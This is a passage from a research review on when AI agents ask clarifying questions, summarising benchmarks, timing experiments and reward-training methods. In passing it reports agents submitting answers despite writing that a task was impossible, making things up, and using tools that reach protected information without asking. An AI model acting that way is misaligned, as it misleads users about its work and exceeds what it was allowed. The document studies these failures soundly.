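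CondAmbigQA found that ordinary reasoning agents ask less when they reason more. It ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. At every level above "low", the agent asked for very little clarification, and its scores did not improve steadily. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The paper suggests that a model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether it should ask. It tested only small, cheap models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

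One of those models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did best without asking anything, because it often answered several readings at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. This worked partly because the scoring did not penalize length. Agents can often cover several readings this way, though not when booking a flight, and doing so lowers the value of asking. For example, the sales agent could send both sets of totals side by side. If the extra columns make the report worth 9 to the manager instead of 10, a question can add at most 1.

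### Asking compared with being corrected

The rule that c must be below 0.3d assumes that the manager will notice a wrong report and say what is wrong with it, but people don't reliably do either.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read conversations from the experiment, imagine that they had meant a particular thing, and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, people rejected only eight. By the researchers' count, six of the answers that people let through looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. A report for the wrong quarter looks satisfactory too. If the manager notices the mistake with probability n, guessing is worth 7 + 0.3n(10 − d), and the agent should ask if

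c < 3 − 0.3n(10 − d).

When d = 2 and the manager always notices, a question is worth asking only if its cost is below 0.6. If the manager notices half the time, the limit rises to 1.8.

A user who notices a mistake may still not explain it. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people had facts that a planning agent needed. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Rejecting the plan was still useful. The agent could revise its plan twice, and the share of plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 32.9% to 7.6%.

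Relying on corrections is therefore reasonable when the agent can try again before a mistake has consequences and the user is likely to spot the mistake. Simulations probably understate the effort this takes. Each time REVOIR's simulated user corrected an answer, it wrote a sentence hinting at the intended meaning, and people are less helpful than that.

### When to ask during a long task

An agent with dozens of steps ahead of it can also keep working and ask later. Waiting does no harm while the next steps are the same under every reading of the request, and the agent may find the answer in a file. Once the readings call for different steps, each further step may be wasted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the sales manager's, in which an agent takes 30 actions on the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal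 quarters.

Researchers measured how the value of an answer to a clarifying question changes with delay. They used 84 variants of tasks from three benchmarks, and each variant's instructions had something missing. MCP-Atlas has short tasks with software tools (6–20 actions), TheAgentCompany simulates office work (6–49 actions), and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code (1–121 actions). The missing piece was the goal, such as the format of the result; an input, such as where to find the data; a constraint; or background context. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

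The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experimenters inserted a message with the missing information, such as a request for the result in CSV format, after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions that the model usually needed with full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent either had full instructions from the start or never got the missing information. The agents made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 6,048 runs. The table gives the share of cases (one task variant with one model) in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

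| Benchmark, missing piece (cases) | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
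| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, and that information about inputs keeps some until about halfway. They explain this by how much of the work depends on the missing piece. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on it, then

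VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

on the assumption that the agent cannot undo those actions. Nearly everything an agent does depends on its goal. In one task the user wanted data for a spreadsheet. Told early that this meant CSV, the agents produced CSV from the start. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their work around JSON, a different format, and had to throw away three to five actions. At 90% all of them had finished in the wrong format. A missing input affects fewer steps, and an agent can often find it without help. When a task mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, agents listed the tables and looked through the columns until they found the right one.

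The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The steep fall for goals appears only on MCP-Atlas, where the drop between 10% and 30% amounts to five cases out of 18. Answers about inputs on the same benchmark also lost most of their early benefit by 30%, falling from 0.13 to 0.03 above the "never" column. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal at 90% still helped a great deal (0.71 against 0.46), perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. That result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference.

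The other two kinds of information add little. On MCP-Atlas, agents with full instructions did no better than agents without the constraints. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit of constraints declined slowly, with scores falling from 0.81 when agents received them at 10% to 0.68 at 90%, against 0.56 without them. The context results rest on five cases in one benchmark and 12 in another.

The researchers also found that the models tended to succeed and fail on the same task variants, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 in TheAgentCompany. They take this as a sign that the timing effects depend on the tasks and not on particular models, but the models would also agree if some tasks were simply harder than others. The measurements of wasted work are more consistent. In TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that an agent with full instructions would not have taken rose from 0% to 21.7%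 as the message came later, and it also rose on the other benchmarks. Checking the goal in the first few steps is still good advice, since it takes little effort and no result in the study clearly counts against it.

Gulati and colleagues then gave three of the models a tool for asking the user questions and observed when the models used it, in 300 sessions on seven underspecified tasks from TheAgentCompany. A simulated user supplied the missing information when asked.

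| Model (100 sessions each) | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because every task was missing information and the model asked questions in about half the sessions. The paper also concludes that no model asks within the best window. But the evidence that questions about goals should come early is mainly from MCP-Atlas, and the sessions were run in TheAgentCompany, where the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference.

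The models' prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash had that instruction in all 100 of its sessions but never asked a question.

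## How often and how well current agents ask

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and carries on anyway. Most benchmarks cannot detect either failure because their tasks come with complete instructions. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took complete tasks and introduced gaps that an agent can fill only by asking. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

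### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. In half, the agent must change real code, and in the other half it must answer a question by writing an SQL database query. Annotators edited each task to contain three to five "blockers", 1,131 in all. Of these blockers, 42% are missing values that the agent needs, such as how short a "quick" pit stop is. Another 36% are requests with several valid readings, such as "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

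In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent can get answers about a task's blockers only by calling a tool named ask_human. A language model behind the tool compares each question with a list of those blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve.

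Agents discover most blockers only when they look at the code or the database. To check this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. The timing experiments by Gulati and colleagues favored asking about the goal early, but an agent can't ask early about a gap it hasn't yet encountered.

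The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two fractions:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5 = 0.8 and its precision is 4/50 = 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88 = 0.145. An ordinary average of the two would be 0.44.

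Unlike the value of information, Ask-F1 does not depend on what is at stake. In HiL-Bench, an agent cannot complete a task until it has resolved every blocker. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with four questions gets an Ask-F1 of 0.89 but will fail the task, while one that resolves all five with ten questions gets 0.67 and can succeed. Most managers would prefer the second agent, so the score needs to be read together with the success rate.

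The table gives both, in percent. An agent succeeds on a task if at least one of its three attempts is correct.

| Task type and model | Success, full information | Success, may ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 14 | 55 | 22 |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 23 | 54 | 32 |
| Database: GPT-5.5 | not given | 27 | 52 | 69 | 59 |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 59 | 36 | 44 |
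| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 61 | 54 | 57 |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 39 | 63 | 43 | 51 |
| Code: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67 | 2 | 24 | 57 | 33 |
| Code: GPT-5.4 | 67 | 1 | 27 | 52 | 36 |
| Code: GPT-5.5 | not given | 32 | 55 | 43 | 48 |
| Code: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 5 | 36 | 48 | 41 |
| Code: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 30 |
| Code: Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 15 | 35 | 27 | 31 |

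Part of the large drop from the first column to the second comes from the requirement to resolve every blocker, which means an agent can ask about most of what is missing and still fail most of the time. If an agent finds each blocker with probability 0.61, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks, and the chances are independent, it finds all four in a task with probability 0.61⁴ = 0.14. It does so in at least one of three attempts with probability 0.36, close to the measured 39%.

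These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones do much better. In October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first on HiL-Bench with a score of 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. The highest score on its June list, which ranked models by success over three attempts, was 27.7. If the October list uses the same measure, the best score has nearly tripled in about four months and is close to what earlier models achieved with full information. The claim in the paper's abstract that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is therefore probably out of date. However, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers may have trained on similar gaps, and the scores could overstate how much better agents have become at noticing other kinds of gaps.

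### How the model families failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by type of error.

The older GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without doubting them, and asked only one or two questions per task. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 searched for any badge. In another task, it used a column for economic resilience in its query even though, according to the documentation, the database had no such column.

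Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, but many were too broad to get an answer. When it had nobody to ask, 56% of its tool-use failures came from never making the decisive call. That share fell to 18% when ask_human was available, but most of the remaining failures were calls with the wrong details. Being able to ask did not have this effect on coding tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty but doesn't act on it. Their main figure for this is that Claude had clear evidence its answer was wrong in 45% of its "alignment" failures on database tasks, which are failures where an agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up. But that is nine of 20 attempts, all made when Claude had nobody to ask. When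 the models could ask, the figure was 40% for Claude, 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31% for Gemini, so Claude hardly stood out.

These patterns can evidently change a great deal between releases of the same model family, although the paper describes them as stable properties of each family. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the coding blockers, twice as many as GPT-5.4, and its success rate on those tasks was 32%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4.

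### Rewarding relevant questions

The same researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning could teach Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better. Each question that targeted a blocker added 0.3 to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found.

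In a task with five blockers, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Another question raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new blocker is above one in six, the point at which the expected gain (0.5 × 1/6) equals the expected penalty (0.1 × 5/6). The 50-question agent in the earlier example would score 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, while an agent that found the same four blockers with four questions would score 2.

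The researchers trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 unseen tasks of either type. Precision, recall and success all improved. Each version also asked better questions on the type of task it wasn't trained on, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues infer that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve.

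The transfer is good evidence that the model didn't just learn tricks specific to databases or to code. But every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, so the model could also have improved by learning that something is always missing. Adding tasks with nothing missing, where the model should ask no questions, would test this. The reward gave no credit for finishing the task, so the higher success rate was a by-product of better questions.

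### Blanks and vague phrases

Agents recover much more of their performance when there are fewer gaps and they are in the request itself. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions of existing tasks. They ran agents on each incomplete version to see whether the missing information mattered, and kept 285 versions. In 121 of these, every trial failed without the information. In 70, agents reliably worked out what was missing without needing to ask.

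The table gives success over three attempts, in percent, on the 100 versions from MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of short tasks with software tools.

| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, may ask | Two missing | Two missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
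| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

When they could ask, four of the five models did better with two pieces of information missing than with one. Larger gaps are probably easier to notice. Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for an agent than no information, because the agent confidently assumes a meaning.

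*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of ambiguous and missing information. It used seven versions of each of 48 office and programming tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary (ambiguous goal) or a request that named the file without saying what to produce (missing goal). Five models ran every version three times in each of four agent programs, making 20,160 runs in total.

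Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the average result of the same model and program on the complete version of the task. This assumes that one question gets the user to supply everything missing. In the table, "success" means that the agent finished the task and kept to all its constraints.

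| What is unclear | Finished (%) | Kept to constraints (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
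| Constraints, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents succeeded half as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. But answers would have raised their success rate by about 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, and only 7 when it was ambiguous. This is probably because agents ask more often when the goal is missing, which fits the finding about "the file".

Missing constraints are the worrying case because agents do the work but break the rules. In one task, the complete version forbids access to secret material, and the version with missing constraints omits that ban. The zero in the last row is partly due to the test's design, which scores agents against rules nobody gave them. Still, the agents had tools that could access protected information and seldom asked before using them.

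Search agents also miss ambiguities. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports on DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese research questions with ambiguities along the way. The best of eleven models answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when the instructions didn't warn of ambiguity. Searching repeatedly often gave worse results than guessing.

### The software around the model

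How often an agent asks depends partly on its harness, the program that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. AM-Bench tested the same five models in four harnesses. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, mainly because of NullClaw. No harness was best for every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

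Commercial coding tools differ in the same way. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of them. GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 29% of all tasks in the original harness, but it succeeded on 7% in OpenAI's Codex with the default instructions. When the researchers added a custom tool for questions and told the agent that it "MUST ask" and would fail if it didn't, its success rate rose to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best custom instructions for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%.

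Some of the default settings discourage questions once the agent has started implementing a plan, so part of the low score results from a product decision. But the improved instructions also included a rule against relying on answers implicit in the code. That rule does no harm in HiL-Bench, because the code there never contains the answer. At the sales manager's firm, an agent with the same instructions would ask which months make up a fiscal quarter even though last year's report already shows them.

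### When a question loses points

A good assistant should ask some people more questions than others, since it has no need to check with a colleague who leaves out only what is obvious. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a game in which an agent builds block structures from instructions. An instruction might call for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack next to it, without giving the yellow stack's height, which most people would assume is also three.

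Two speakers each give the agent 20 instructions, and after each one the agent learns what the speaker meant. Pragmatic Pia leaves out details only when the usual assumption is right. Literal Lisa gives 12 incomplete instructions, and the usual assumption is right for only four of them. The agent earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question.

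If the usual assumption is right with probability p, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average and asking earns 5, so the agent should ask when p is below 0.75. On Pia's 12 incomplete instructions, guessing earns 120 points and asking earns 60. On Lisa's, guessing loses 40 points and asking earns 60.

| Who built | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
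| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |
| People who asked at least once | 5.5 | 7.4 | – |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. In a pilot without the penalty, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. With the penalty, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking, while Gemini kept asking both speakers about nearly everything. So telling an agent that questions carry a penalty can change how many it asks without making it better at choosing them.

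Oddly, GPT-5.1 never asked Lisa anything in the version with questions, although it had registered in a separate experiment that she was unreliable. In that experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and GPT-5.1's ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, the largest difference among the three models.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The table includes only the 40 participants who asked questions and leaves out the other half, who never asked any. Those 40 received no answers and lost no points. The figures for the models seem to come from only four sessions each, and all three models are from 2025.

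### Questions in real coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions from real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, so Claude classified how complex each task was and why work stopped.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. According to a CFA UK repost that appears to reproduce Anthropic's own summary, on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked more than twice as often as humans interrupted it. Both statements can be true, because the first compares Claude Code's behavior across tasks and the second compares Claude Code with its users.

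Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also have more points where a question could arise.

The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details | 32% |
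| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were for a vague or incomplete request, although many of the choices between approaches probably also depended on the user's preferences. The 32% of user interruptions may include some that Claude could have prevented by asking a question.

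New users let Claude act without approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An agent's own questions therefore matter more as people stop checking every action.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the rates may not apply to other developers' models. Nearly all the work in the study was software engineering. Nobody recorded whether a question was useful or what Claude should have asked but didn't, so the study has no equivalent of precision or recall.

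### What simulated users leave out

The benchmarks can measure recall because their designers know exactly what information is missing. But they replace the user with a program that is unusually easy to deal with. The ask_human tool immediately gives a complete and correct answer, no matter how often the agent has already asked. In LHAW, a language model with the original instructions plays the user. It answers questions about whatever was removed and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment.

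In the planning sessions recorded for *From Questions to Decisions*, real users often responded to a wrong plan without giving the fact that would have corrected it. Ordinary simulated users seldom did this. Doing well in HiL-Bench shows that an agent can find a gap and describe it, but not that it would notice an incomplete answer and follow it up.

A simulated user can also be stricter than a person. In HiL-Bench, each question can resolve at most one blocker. A manager would answer both parts of "Which quarter do you mean, and should I subtract returns?", but an agent that asks this in HiL-Bench gets only one of the answers. The simulated user also rejects questions it classifies as too broad, whereas a colleague might ask what the agent meant.

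Tests that use a program in place of the user miss some effects of asking. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of questions: they interrupt the user, delay the work and, if there are too many, erode trust. The program doesn't simulate a user who loses their train of thought, stops using the product, changes their mind halfway through, as some Claude Code users did, or admits to not knowing the answer. Every blocker in HiL-Bench has exactly one correct resolution, so the test excludes cases where a manager hasn't decided yet.

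Developers can fix part of this by making simulated users less helpful. *From Questions to Decisions* used its sessions with people to adjust a simulated operator, whose replies then matched human ones more closely. This adjustment accounts for what people leave out of their answers. Researchers would still need to let agents interrupt people during their own work to measure how many questions they will tolerate.

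## Training models to ask useful questions

Agents probably ask so few questions partly because of how developers train them. A rater might compare two replies to the sales manager's request, a finished report by calendar quarter and a question about which quarters the manager means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters give a correct report 10 points, a wrong one 0, and a bare question 3 because it gives them nothing to use. If 70% of raters have calendar quarters in mind, the calendar-quarter report averages 7 points, so a model trained on these ratings learns to guess rather than ask.

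The ranking reverses if the conversation runs one turn longer. The rater answers the question and gets the right report, so asking scores 9 even after losing a point for the interruption.

Rewards for completing a task have a different weakness. If the manager happens to mean calendar quarters, an agent that guesses "calendar" gets the same reward as one that asked. Over many tasks, asking should earn more reward because some guesses will be wrong, but the model can learn this only if it tries asking during training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the attempts includes a question, training can't reinforce asking. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained one version of their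 model with a reward only for the final answer, and it asked about just 8.7% of ambiguous requests.

### Looking further into the conversation

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models using the conversation turns that follow a clarifying question in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025). Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues describe the method in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). Simulated users with different readings of an ambiguous request answer the model's candidate question, and the method favors the question whose answers best help the model recover each user's reading. It would therefore choose "Calendar or fiscal quarters?" over "Can you tell me more about the report?"

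Two related projects use longer conversations. STaR-GATE (2024) has a model question simulated users, then trains it on the conversations that make an ideal answer most likely. A model with information the questioner doesn't have writes that ideal answer. CollabLLM (2025) rewards a mixture of task performance, efficiency and engagement over simulated future turns, and its developers also tested it with people on open-ended writing tasks. The mixture matters because rewarding engagement alone could favor an agent that keeps people talking.

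Li and colleagues object that STaR-GATE doesn't credit each question separately. If an agent asks three questions and only one gets the crucial fact, training on the whole conversation reinforces all three.

### CIGAsk

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, scores each question by the reply it gets. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, mainly on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. GPT-4o played the user. They gave it the user's intended meaning but instructed it to answer only what the model asked and never to give figures.

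After each reply, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The reward is

0.3 × [log P(right answer | with reply) − log P(right answer | without reply)],

using natural logarithms, with the bracket limited to between −0.5 and 2. These invented numbers show how it behaves:

| The user's reply | P without reply | P with reply | Difference in logs | Reward |
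|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the missing year | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Repeats the request in other words | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Points to the wrong row | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69, raised to −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Confirms what was already clear | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In one example from PACIFIC, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" without saying which year. A model that had only been told it could ask questions replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and answered correctly.

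The copy that scores the questions stays frozen so that the measure doesn't change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues had the model in training score its own questions instead, it asked clarifying questions for 23.3% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% when the frozen copy scored them.

This reward can improve a model's questions, but it has nothing to compare when the model doesn't ask. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus that depends on whether annotators labeled the request ambiguous:

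| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request has probability p of being ambiguous, the bonus averages 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so asking earns more when p is above one third. The training program later rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which can move this threshold. Only 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, so a model that asked every time would lose points overall.

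Li and colleagues tested the two rewards by removing them. The answer score in the table measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Original model, free to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
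| + reward for the final answer | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| + final answer and reply reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| + final answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| + all three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus clearly makes the model ask more questions. The evidence about answer quality is weaker, because each result comes from a single training run. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, below the 0.736 scored with no bonus. This suggests that scores vary considerably between runs, perhaps by as much as the differences in the table.

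### Questions worth asking about software

CIGAsk requires a known correct answer of a few words, which a software repair doesn't have. Running a coding agent to completion after every practice question would also take too much computation. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead studied what makes a question useful, then rewarded questions with those properties.

Researchers took 500 reports of software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, and removed different kinds of information. In a sample of 700 incomplete reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers estimated that information about the error itself, such as a program's crash message, contributed most to success. Details of how to make the repair came second, contributing about half as much. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is tentative.

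Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people most often leave out information that matters less, but their figures conflict. In their table, error information was missing from 65% of badly underspecified reports and expected behavior from 33%, while their text reverses the two. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, which greatly weakens their argument.

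A question can concern the right subject and still be useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to request things a user could copy or observe:

- "Share the stack trace" (the record of where a program failed), rather than "What is the middleware execution order?"
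- "Which Python version?", rather than "What is the optimal version?"
- A ten-line script that shows the problem, rather than a description of the whole system.
- The output of a particular command, rather than a prediction of what would happen after a redesign.

The researchers used these findings to build CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward averages four scores between 0 and 1, for avoiding questions the report already answers, avoiding generic or repeated questions, asking what users can answer, and asking about useful kinds of information. A set of questions that scores badly on either of the first two gets no credit for the rest, because the model could otherwise earn a high score for answerable questions by asking for facts it had already read.

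The test used 250 incomplete reports from projects that were not in the training data. GPT-5 played the user.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Answerable | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| CLARITI, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 38% | 24.2% |
| CLARITI, without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
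| CLARITI, without the usefulness reward | 2.2 | 39% | 32.0% |
| Nobody, complete report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI fixed about as many problems as GPT-5 (92 versus 89) and asked 41% fewer questions, which saves the user effort. It asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. However, nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions still had no answer in the complete report.

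Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success fell to 24.4% without the answerability reward, and they conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. GPT-5 Nano's results don't fit this explanation well. It asked twice as many questions, with the same share answerable, and still raised success to 29.6%. The version without the reward may instead have collected too few useful answers.

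### Learning the goal, or finishing the task

Training can also reward a question for how much its answer reveals about the user's whole goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this for agents whose tool calls fail because a detail is missing. The reward is how much the question and its answer raise the average log probability of the words in a written statement of the user's goal, and it is zero if the agent doesn't ask. The simulated user gives information only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague requests for help.

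Unlike CIGAsk, this method uses the model being trained to do the scoring. The reward rose steadily and showed no sign of collapse, so scoring with a frozen copy doesn't seem necessary in every setting.

After training on 500 conversations about online shopping, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, asked questions on behalf of five larger agents in 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% with no questions to 27.3%, and the model asked 1.2 times per task. An 8-billion-parameter model without this training asked 2.6 times per task, and the agents' success rate was 23.0%.

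A separate comparison with one of the agents tested a reward for questions that an AI judge rated highly. This reward matched the information-gain reward on shopping tasks, but success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, below the 14.3% achieved when the agent asked no questions.

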